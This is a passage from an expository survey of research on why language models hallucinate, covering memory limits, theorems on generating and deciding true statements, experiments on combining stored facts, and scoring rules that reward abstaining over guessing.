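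In all twelve runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the optimum. Pretraining made it learn faster, but it ended up no closer to the optimum on ISBNs, which have some structure, than on random numbers. In one ISBN run, it stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an ideal tester with that much memory would be as confident in about 9% of non-facts as in facts. These runs support the theory well for models trained to score candidates, but none tested a chatbot that writes its own answers and can say "I don't know".

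### Patterns and real memory limits

Real facts have patterns, which can save memory. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has the rule for grandmothers doesn't need to store that Carol is Alice's grandmother. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) analyses a related error, in which a model gives the wrong answer to a question whose answer it saw in training. If every question has ten equally likely answers, each stored answer takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 answers. If each stored fact determines the answers to ten questions, the same 160 bits cover about 480 questions. When Wang, Xu and Guo taught invented facts to Qwen3-8B, errors on those facts rose as the number of facts grew. The rise came later with larger adapters, and also when sets of questions shared underlying facts.

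*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the rules themselves also take up memory. In the paper's account, a model's total memory must cover the rules, any record of which examples were in the training set, and log₂(1/ε) bits for each fact that doesn't follow from the rules. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial family-like relations with the same number of facts but 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. When the threshold was low enough to accept every fact, a model of a given size accepted more false statements if there were more rules. This effect was weaker in larger models.

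*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that language models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could store about 100 million facts at 19.9 bits each if it stored nothing else. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is much smaller. Learning grammar and reasoning patterns reduces the training penalty more than memorising random facts does, so the model learns those patterns first, and the usual techniques for preventing overfitting discourage memorisation.

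Pan and colleagues trained language models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters answered questions about the same people in faultless grammar, but invented nearly all of the answers. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model had room for more than 1,000 bits per profile, so its size alone can't explain its errors. The number of times it saw each fact also mattered. This fits the idea of a smaller effective memory, but nobody can work out the theorem's memory budget from a model's parameter count.

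Other evidence suggests that lack of memory isn't always the main problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage that came before each one. But without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to answer differently worded questions reliably for 25–33% of the facts. When models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. However, Wikipedia facts are probably among the best represented in training data. The test also didn't measure how many false statements the models would accept, which is where a shortage of memory should show according to Guo and Li's theorem.

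### More memory inside the model, or a store outside it

Guo and Li see two remedies. One is to train the model further on the facts that matter, so that it devotes more memory to them. In their experiments, the adapters stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, roughly a tenth as much as the networks trained from scratch. Teaching a model new facts can also increase its errors about older ones, according to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which proposes a training method that limits how far the model's outputs drift. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that even a small amount of new data could markedly increase hallucination when a whole type of knowledge was new to the model. Further training therefore seems best suited to a short, stable list, with tests to check that the rest of the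 model's knowledge is intact.

The other remedy is to keep the facts in an outside store, where storage is plentiful and a program can copy entries exactly. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built this into pretraining. They moved 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database and left the looked-up values out of the training penalty, so training did not reward the model for memorising them, and it learned to look them up instead. When a model with 382 million parameters wrote short biographies, the share of its claims that a trusted source supported rose from 14.0% to 31.9%. The much larger LLaMA2-7B, without a database, scored 34.0%.

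*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that searches its store of facts with the network's internal numbers instead of a written query. With only 360 million parameters, the model roughly matched GPT-4o mini on a revised version of SimpleQA and scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These are large gains for such small models, but about two thirds of the claims in the earlier model's biographies still lacked support. The database guarantees only that a copied value is one of its entries. The model can still fail to look something up, send the wrong query or write something false around the result, and the record of legal research tools gives a better idea of how often this happens in practice.

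## Producing new true statements from true examples

An external store of facts can return only what someone has put into it, but people also expect a language model to say true things that nobody has written down. A program trained only on true statements might learn to produce new ones. Theorists have found that it can do this safely only if its designer knows something in advance about what the facts are like, or if the program keeps to a narrow range of output.

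### Choosing between two models

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) use Kalai and Vempala's measure of a model's hallucination rate, which is the probability that a statement it generates is not a fact. They assume that the training examples come from a source that produces only true statements, and that the training method has access to these examples but not to the full set of facts.

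A developer might have only true statements about rivers as examples and have to choose between two finished models, one that generates only statements about castles and one that generates only statements about bridges. One model is always right and the other always wrong, but the developer can't tell which from the river statements. Any selection rule must pick one of the two at least half the time, and as far as the data show, that one could be the false model. In that case, the rule picks a model with a hallucination rate of 100% at least half the time, even though a model with a rate of 0% was available.

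Wu and colleagues admit that this case is rather pathological, because the examples have nothing to do with either model. Their main theorem therefore uses examples that overlap with both. The facts now include everything that one model can generate and a large, scattered sample of what the other can generate. The source takes half its examples from each group. The training data can reveal which model is which only if one of the scattered facts appears more than once. The scattered sample is so large relative to the square of the number of examples that the chance of no repeat is at least 75%. Any rule will therefore pick the wrong model more than a third of the time in at least one possible world. The wrong model's output is still entirely false, because the scattered facts are a negligible share of the infinitely many statements it can generate.

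Truthful data alone are therefore not enough. But the proof depends heavily on the developer having only two models to choose from. If a model that repeats the examples were also available, the rule could always pick it. A real network can represent a vast number of models, probably including some cautious ones, so the theorem doesn't show that training a real network must fail.

### When every unseen statement looks alike

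*Innovation* removes the restriction to given models. The paper defines a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When the data are true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate. The paper proves that the converse nearly always holds under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: facts are rare among possible statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

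The proof is short. If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that gives probability to even one of them therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. A second theorem concerns the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

In the earlier example of 10,000 real book references, each with a million plausible false versions, K/|U| is about one in a million. If δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the new references the model generates are false.

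This argument does not depend on calibration. Under these assumptions, making a model less calibrated prevents hallucination only if the model also stops producing new statements. The model that gives memorised birthdays and otherwise says "I don't know" produces no new statements.

The paper also reports a small experiment with 2,350 customer reviews and six simple models, ranging from a bigram model to one that uses the previous six words. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges (the researchers and four language models) only assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual claims from a present-day chatbot.

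### Knowing what shape the facts have

When facts follow a pattern, some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others. Suppose the training data include the facts that a bakery is open at 9:40 and at 16:15. If its opening hours form one unbroken stretch, it must also be open at 12:30. A program that has this rule can generate that new statement without risk of error.

Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The developer specifies a class of possible fact sets in advance, such as all unbroken stretches of the day. The true set must belong to the class, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how varied its members are. The VC dimension is the largest number of items for which every combination is possible. For a bakery with unbroken hours, it is 2. The bakery could be open at both of any two times, at neither or at either one alone, but with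 three times, it can't be open at the first and last and closed at the middle one.

The training method first discards every set in the class that conflicts with an example. It then looks for the most informative model whose output would fall outside each remaining set at most a share ε of the time. Because the true set is among those remaining, the model's hallucination rate is at most ε. With enough examples, the source itself would very probably pass the same test, so the chosen model is at least as informative as the source. "Informative" can mean, for instance, that it generates unseen statements at least as often. The number of examples needed is at most

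n = C × (d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension, δ is the permitted risk of failure and C is a constant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search for such a model is not computationally efficient.

The method must also be free to build any model. In one example, the true statements are one of two sets of 100. The sets share one statement, which is the only one the source ever produces. If the method must pick one set and generate its statements with equal probability, then for at least one of the two possible truths, it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong set, which makes 99% of its output false. An unrestricted method can repeat the shared statement and make no errors.

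The guarantee fails if the developer specifies the wrong class. If the bakery closes for lunch, the program will confidently state that it is open at 12:30. A broader class would be safer, but it takes more examples to learn. Facts with no pattern need an extremely broad class. If each person can have any birthday, the VC dimension equals the number of people, because if we pick one date for each person, any combination of correct and incorrect dates is possible. The formula then requires many more examples than there are people, and by that point nearly everyone will probably have appeared in the data.

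Corpus-bound honesty allows the statement about 12:30 if the training data include the rule that the hours are unbroken, because the statement then follows logically from the data. If the rule is only the developer's assumption, the statement goes beyond the data, and its truth depends on whether the assumption is correct.

### Generation in the limit

A developer who can't name a simple class may still be able to list the possibilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game based on work on language learning by Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. The game starts with a list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. The list may be endless, but it must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An opponent secretly chooses one candidate as the true language and reveals its strings one at a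 time, in any order, eventually including every string. After each example, the program must output a string from the true language that the opponent hasn't yet shown, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right.

Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the program doesn't know which number is the right one. After seeing 12 and 18, it can work out that the unknown number divides both, and therefore divides 6. Every multiple of 6 is then safe to output. The program never outputs a wrong number, but it may leave out correct ones at first. If the unknown number is 3, it leaves out 9 and 21 until an example such as 15 shows that they are safe too.

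In harder cases, no new string is certain to belong to the true language. For example, if the language is the multiples of an unknown number plus a finite set of unrelated extras, all the examples seen so far might be extras. For a similar case, Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest taking the two largest numbers seen and adding their difference to the larger. If the examples are 7, 5, 11, 14 and 21, the outputs from the second example onwards are 9, 15, 17 and 28. If the true language is the multiples of 7 plus the extras 5 and 11, the first three outputs are wrong, but the fourth and all later ones are right. If 1,000 is also an extra, the errors start again when it appears and stop after the opponent has shown two larger multiples of 7.

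Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a program can succeed in this way for every countable list. At step t, the program takes the first t candidates and discards those that conflict with the examples. Among the rest, it finds the last candidate that is contained in every remaining candidate before it on the list, and outputs a new string from that candidate.

The method works because only finitely many candidates come before the true language on the list. Any of them that lack one of its strings drop out when the opponent shows that string. Once these have dropped out, the true language lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so it passes the test. Any later candidate that also passes must lie inside the true language, so all its strings are valid.

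This guarantee is much weaker than soundness. The program makes only finitely many errors, but their number depends on the true language and the order of the examples, so nobody can tell whether the last error has already happened. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that if the list of candidates is finite, the program never errs after a fixed number of examples, which is known from the list alone.

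### What validity costs in breadth

The general method avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, so it may generate from only a tiny part of the truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every valid generator must lose breadth in this way. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that the loss is unavoidable for some lists of candidates, at least if breadth means being able to cover the whole truth after the examples stop.

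In their example, the true language is either all whole numbers, including negatives, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The opponent begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this went on forever, the truth would be "from 0 upwards", so at some point the program must be set to produce only finitely many negative numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the program is set to produce only finitely many numbers below −1. Then it shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the truth is "all whole numbers". But if the examples had stopped at any of these moments, the program would have left out nearly all the negative numbers.

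Allowing a single error is sometimes enough to avoid the problem. If the true language is either all whole numbers or all whole numbers except one, a program can ignore the examples and list 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. The list will include every number in the language and at most one number outside it.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, reached a similar conclusion for examples drawn at random. They consider lists for which no program can identify the true candidate in the limit, which include most lists of interest. For these lists, they prove that no generator in a very large class can learn to produce every unseen true string without also producing false ones. The class includes any system that produces text one token at a time, even one that can call on a code interpreter or another model. The result therefore still applies when a model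 is given extra tools, unless they bring in information that the examples lack.

Under the proof's strict standard, a generator fails if it can produce even one false string, however improbable, or if there is any true string it can never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often a system must err or how much it must leave out.

Later work measured how much of the true language a program can produce. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the true strings in a fixed order and measures what share of the first n the program ever outputs, as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that for every countable list of candidate languages, a program can eventually output only true strings and still cover at least half of the true language. No program can guarantee more, because the opponent can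 reveal about half of the strings before the program outputs them. This is consistent with Charikar and Pabbaraju's result, because here the program never stops receiving examples.

If the opponent permanently withholds some strings and reveals only a share α of the true language, the best guaranteed coverage falls to α/2. Even coverage of one half is an average that can hide large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists, every eventually valid program must skip almost all the strings in arbitrarily long stretches of the true language.

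### Allowing errors at a limited rate

A user might accept occasional errors in return for broader answers. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows a program to make errors forever as long as they become ever rarer. A program that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in its first million outputs, and its error rate tends to zero.

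Allowing errors at a vanishing rate can greatly increase coverage when the examples reveal little. If the opponent reveals 10% of the true language, a program that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee coverage of only 5%. The program by Strauss and colleagues, which may keep making errors at a vanishing rate, guarantees at least 90%, essentially everything the opponent withheld. It mixes safe outputs with exploratory ones that may be wrong.

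Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, consider uncountable collections of languages, to which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't apply. In one, each language is a path through an endless tree that forks in two at every level. The first point on the path holds one string, the second two, the third three, and so on. Once the opponent shows any string at a point, the others there are safe to output. When the opponent has shown them all, the program has to guess which branch comes next, and the opponent can always take the other one.

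The program therefore never stops making errors, but they become rarer because each level has more strings than the last. After 100 levels, the opponent has shown 5,050 strings and the program has made at most 100 errors, or about 2%. After 1,000 levels, the error rate is at most about 0.2%.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest rate a program can achieve. The lowest rate is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, where the program has no prior knowledge of what the truth is like. The opponent can always show a number larger than any that has come up so far, so nothing the program outputs ever turns out to be true.

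Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. For one collection, a program can eventually stop making errors while covering a negligible share of the truth, but it can't guarantee a larger share at any permitted rate of hallucination. Panigrahi and colleagues built these collections for their proofs, so the results don't indicate what error rate real facts would require.

### Learning from false examples

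Labelled examples of falsehoods can supply some of the missing knowledge. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a program given both true and false strings, correctly labelled, can achieve full validity and full breadth for every countable list. In the whole-number example, labelling −5 as false would rule out "all whole numbers" and every starting point at or below −5.

They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. But the proof assumes that the labels are always right and eventually cover every string, while human raters make mistakes and see only a small sample of what a model can produce.

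How much a label helps also depends on the kind of fact. A statement that the bakery is closed at 12:30 would correct the program's mistake about lunch and show that there is a break in the opening hours. A statement that Mia Holdner was not born on 3 June still leaves 364 possible dates.

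## Answering only what follows logically from accepted statements

A program can avoid guessing about unseen statements if it asserts only what follows logically from statements it already accepts. In a small domain, it can work out every consequence.

Take a family of ten. Ada and Bruno are the parents of Clara and David. Clara and Emil are the parents of Greta and Hugo, and David and Flora are the parents of Ida and Jonas. The program accepts twelve facts, one for each parent and child, such as "Ada was born before Clara". It also has two rules:

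- If X was born before Y, and Y was born before Z, then X was born before Z.
- If X was born before Y, then Y was not born before X.

The program applies the rules again and again until they produce nothing new. The first rule adds eight statements, one for each grandparent and grandchild. The second adds a denial for each of the 20 statements the program now has, and then it stops. Ten people allow 90 questions of the form "Was X born before Y?":

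| Question | Answer | Questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Was Ada born before Clara? | Yes (accepted fact) | 12 |
| Was Ada born before Greta? | Yes (first rule) | 8 |
| Was Greta born before Ada? | No (second rule) | 20 |
| Was Greta born before Ida? | Not settled | 50 |

"Not settled" is different from "no". Many databases treat anything they don't list as false. Under that convention, the program would answer "no" both when asked whether Greta was born before Ida and when asked whether Ida was born before Greta, and one of those answers would almost certainly be wrong.

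If the twelve facts are true, every yes or no the program gives is correct. It leaves 50 of the 90 questions unanswered, but only because its facts don't settle them. It therefore has corpus-bound honesty with the highest coverage its facts allow.

### Why arithmetic is different

The family program can finish because it has only 90 questions to consider, but a few axioms about whole numbers have infinitely many consequences. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much of such a domain a program could cover without making errors.

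The paper treats a system as any program that takes a yes-or-no question, always stops, and outputs Yes, No or Abstain. The program can be a neural network, a set of logical rules or a combination.

The argument depends on computably inseparable sets. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always stops can accept every member of one and reject every member of the other. The program may accept or reject anything outside both sets. Even and odd numbers are easy to separate. In the standard example of an inseparable pair, set A contains the programs that stop and output "yes" when run on their own text, and set B contains those that stop and output "no".

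Suppose a program S could separate A from B. A programmer could then write a program R that runs S on whatever text it receives and outputs "no" if S accepts the text and "yes" if S rejects it. When R runs on its own text, it always stops with one of these two answers. If R outputs "yes", it belongs to A, so S must accept it, which makes R output "no". If R outputs "no", it belongs to B, so S must reject it, which makes R output "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so S can't exist.

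Allowing the system to abstain does not solve the problem. If it outputs Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B, a programmer can treat each Abstain as a No, and the resulting program separates A from B.

The same limit holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and that includes enough arithmetic to describe how programs run. If a program stops with "yes" on its own text, the theory can prove this by tracing the steps. If the program stops with "no", the theory can refute the claim that it outputs "yes". A system that output Yes for every provable sentence and No for every refutable one would therefore separate the programs that answer "yes" on their own text from those that answer "no". No program that always stops can separate these two groups, so none can answer every provable and refutable sentence correctly, even if it may abstain on every sentence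 that the theory leaves open.

Imamura takes the inseparability of provable and refutable sentences, which Raymond Smullyan published in 1958, and applies it to systems that may abstain. Imamura claims no new theorem in computability theory. It follows from Smullyan's result that a sound system must abstain on infinitely many sentences that its axioms settle. If it abstained on only finitely many, a programmer could add those answers by hand and produce a system that the result rules out. The theorem does not show how often such sentences come up in practice. It applies to a language model inside a larger system as much as to a model alone, because it concerns only inputs and outputs.

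### Simpler theories and endless searches

The limit doesn't apply to some useful theories, because they are too weak to describe how programs run. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication, and a program can decide whether any sentence in it is true. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that does the same for the real numbers with both operations. Such procedures can be extremely slow. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) cites a proof that deciding a Presburger sentence of length n can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some positive constant c.

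A programmer can also give up the requirement that the program always stop. The program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, output Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence, and output No if it finds a proof of its negation. If the theory is consistent, this search eventually gives the right answer for every sentence that the theory settles. For any other sentence it runs forever, and the user can't tell whether an answer will eventually come.

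With a time limit, the program outputs "I don't know" if it has found nothing after, for example, an hour, instead of searching forever. A longer limit can let it answer more questions and never introduces an error. But no formula can calculate from a sentence how long the program needs to search, because the theorem rules out a program with such a formula. The program's answers are guaranteed because it checks each proof, and that check always ends. Software for machine-checked mathematics relies on the same fact.

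### Infinitely many errors that hardly ever occur

The best-known claim that hallucination is inevitable uses the same kind of argument, but it concerns models that have to answer. Xu and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer and count any other output as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the correct answer.

The proof starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question n is instead defined to differ from the outputs of the first n models, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every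 later question.

The proof constructs this truth to make the models fail, so it need not resemble anything people ask about. It also has no rules connecting one answer to another. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers outside its training data never hallucinates, but argue that once it answers any unseen question, it will be wrong in some possible world. However, the family program correctly answers 28 questions whose answers aren't among its twelve facts, because its two rules exclude every world in which those answers would be wrong.

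*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more optimistic result in the same setting. It first strengthens the negative theorem by constructing a single truth on which every possible language model errs infinitely often. It then proves that, whatever the truth is, enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes.

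The two results are compatible because there can be a tiny probability of being asked any of an infinite set of questions. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A program that answers the first 20 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

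To prove the positive result, Suzuki and colleagues use a program they call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in its training data with the answer, repeats that answer when given the same question, and otherwise outputs nothing. The training questions must come from the same source as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. With enough data, the program will have already stored nearly every question users ask.

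The amount of data is enormous because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ different 20-character texts made up of 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth unless it assumes something about the structure of language or the truth. They don't recommend the Rote Memorizer for practical use.

The two papers support different practical conclusions. Xu and colleagues show that no model can answer every computable question correctly, which is a good reason not to treat one as a universal problem solver. They also conclude that no one should use models for safety-critical decisions without outside aids or human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem gives no error rate, so it can't show that a model is too unreliable for any particular job. They acknowledge that their main theorem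 doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from a database or another tool.

Suzuki and colleagues show that this kind of argument can't explain the errors users actually see, which they attribute to training data and algorithms. Their proof gives no reason to expect that a realistic amount of data would remove those errors. It also covers only questions drawn from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees nothing when someone deliberately asks unusual questions.

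### Combining facts from separate documents

A language model has no separate step that applies rules to its stored facts. Whether it can combine two facts depends on how it learned them, and early experiments found that models often couldn't use even a single fact in the opposite direction from the one they had learned.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) tested models on descriptions of invented people. In one run, a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 learned sentences that gave the description before the name. It then completed 99.9% of new prompts correctly when they kept that order, but 0% when they gave the name and asked for the description. When the fact was in the prompt, however, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly almost every time.

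Reversing a statement must preserve its meaning. Swapping the names in "Ada is Clara's mother" makes the statement false; the correct reversal is "Clara is Ada's child". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a badly designed test could reward a model for reversing statements that can't validly be reversed.

To answer a two-step question, a model must combine facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 sets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 sets. The models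 recalled the single facts, and they answered the two-step questions well if they first wrote down who the spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when the two facts had appeared together in one training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, it was trained on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, although it could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones.

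Balesni and colleagues suggest that the intermediate name has to serve as both an output and an input. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to output "Hay", but finding Hay's birth city requires "Hay" as an input. When the model writes the name down, the name becomes an input for the next step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. It could answer a new two-step question if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed, however long it was trained. The lower layers identified the intermediate item, but the upper layers had not learned to look up that second fact. In one-step questions, the lower layers find the answer themselves, so the upper layers learn only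 to pass it on. A network that ran its data through the same layers twice could use what it had learned about lookups for both steps, and it succeeded on every type of test question.

Training a model on statements that combine two facts helps it answer new two-step questions, but mostly about the people those statements mention. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with six personal details, a friend and an enemy. Small GPT-2 models correctly answered about 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of two-step questions such as "When was X's closest friend born?" The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, in nine combinations of formats. The best combination raised accuracy to 76% on new two-step questions about those people,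 but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2% with all nine. In some conditions, accuracy on single facts about the people left out also fell, to as low as 37%.

Most of these experiments also simplify training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), Zhang and Chen point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real language models learn to predict every token. They tested questions whose intermediate item had never been part of a two-step training example. A standard transformer and two designs that reuse their layers answered almost none of them. A new design that passes the intermediate item back as if it were a written word answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only answers. When the same design was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

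Large models have nevertheless improved at combining familiar facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer without any written reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of them and 34% of three-step questions. These scores depended on adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini's two-step score was 46%. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini used hidden written reasoning, because its developer doesn't let users turn reasoning off.

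A smaller model can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave base models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

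A model that answers immediately can have everything it needs in its training data and still fail to draw a simple conclusion. Even if it abstains instead of guessing, it will then have lower coverage than a corpus-bound system could. Letting the model write out its reasoning solves much of this problem, provided it recalls the right facts.

### Conclusions the data don't support

Training can also teach a model to draw conclusions that don't follow. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The data said that some people lived in Paris and spoke French, and that others lived in Paris, without giving their language. The models correctly inferred that the others spoke French. But when the data paired where people lived with the programming language they used, the models tended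 to infer that a new person from the same place used the same programming language. Four examples of each pairing could be enough to cause this.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The expected language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 across the five models. For the arbitrary pairings, the answer that fitted the pattern had an average rank between 0.15 and 4.55. Ordering all ten answers at random would give an average of 4.5, and putting the five answers of the right type first, in random order, would give 2, so several of the weaker results are little evidence of a learned link. The strongest results are hard to explain by chance, such as OLMo-7B's average ranks of 0.15 for country and programming language and 0.17 for sport and music.

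Huang and colleagues attribute both kinds of inference to how training adjusts the network's weights. Training favours a compact solution that links the city to the language once, instead of storing each person's language separately. This is efficient when the link is real, but training cannot distinguish a real link from a coincidence in the examples. As with the bakery's opening hours, even the inference about French follows from the data only if the data also state the rule that everyone in Paris speaks French.

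Word associations can produce the same mixture of valid and invalid inferences. A model that learns "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might reach the valid conclusion "All X include Z" simply by associating the words. The same association would lead it from "Some X include Y" and "Some Y include Z" to "Some X include Z", which doesn't follow. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) suggests that such associations may be why models trained on statements like these scored above chance on a test of syllogisms.

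The models in that study did much better when the statements were in the prompt. The researchers therefore had a model draw inferences from statements in its prompt and added them to the training data, which improved performance on both syllogisms and reversals. This could recover some of the conclusions that ordinary training misses. But each added inference becomes an accepted statement for the next model, so a developer who wants corpus-bound honesty would have to check every inference before adding it.

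## Released models trained to say that they do not know

A network can lack a fact, or fail to combine two facts it has stored, and still produce a confident answer. Developers can't prevent every such failure, but they can train the network to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. The lower limit on a base model's errors doesn't rule this out, because post-training doesn't have to keep the model calibrated in the text it generates. However, the tests developers use to compare models have mostly given no credit for abstaining.

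### Why tests reward guessing

When a test scores "I don't know" as badly as a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues imagine two otherwise identical models, one that abstains whenever it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on every test of this kind, so a developer who chooses models by their scores will keep the one that hallucinates.

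In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and under its marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. Some of the other tests also use language models as markers, which occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests for hallucination can do much while the main tests reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because the tests still reward guessing when the search fails to settle the question.

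### A penalty that sets the threshold

A test can remove the incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns q − (1 − q) × c points on average. This is above zero only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set c to t/(1 − t), which gives

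expected score = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. At 75% it earns exactly 0, the same as abstaining, and at 90% it earns 0.6. A blind guess at Mia Holdner's birthday loses 2.99 points on average. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9.

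Examiners have long used such penalties for people, as in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main tests of language models and stating the threshold in every question, so that a single model can adapt and do well on all of them. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best on some tests and a bold one on others, and the developer has to choose between them.

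This ability is called behavioural calibration. An inspector can check for it by comparing how often a model answers, and how often it is right, at different thresholds, without asking it to report a probability. At a high threshold, the model may also give a less specific answer, such as "in autumn" when it would probably get the exact date wrong.

The rule makes abstaining worthwhile, but a model can follow it only if something in its computation tracks how likely its answer is to be right. Four leading models of late 2025 scored below zero on SimpleQA even though they were told the penalties.

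### Using the penalty as a reward

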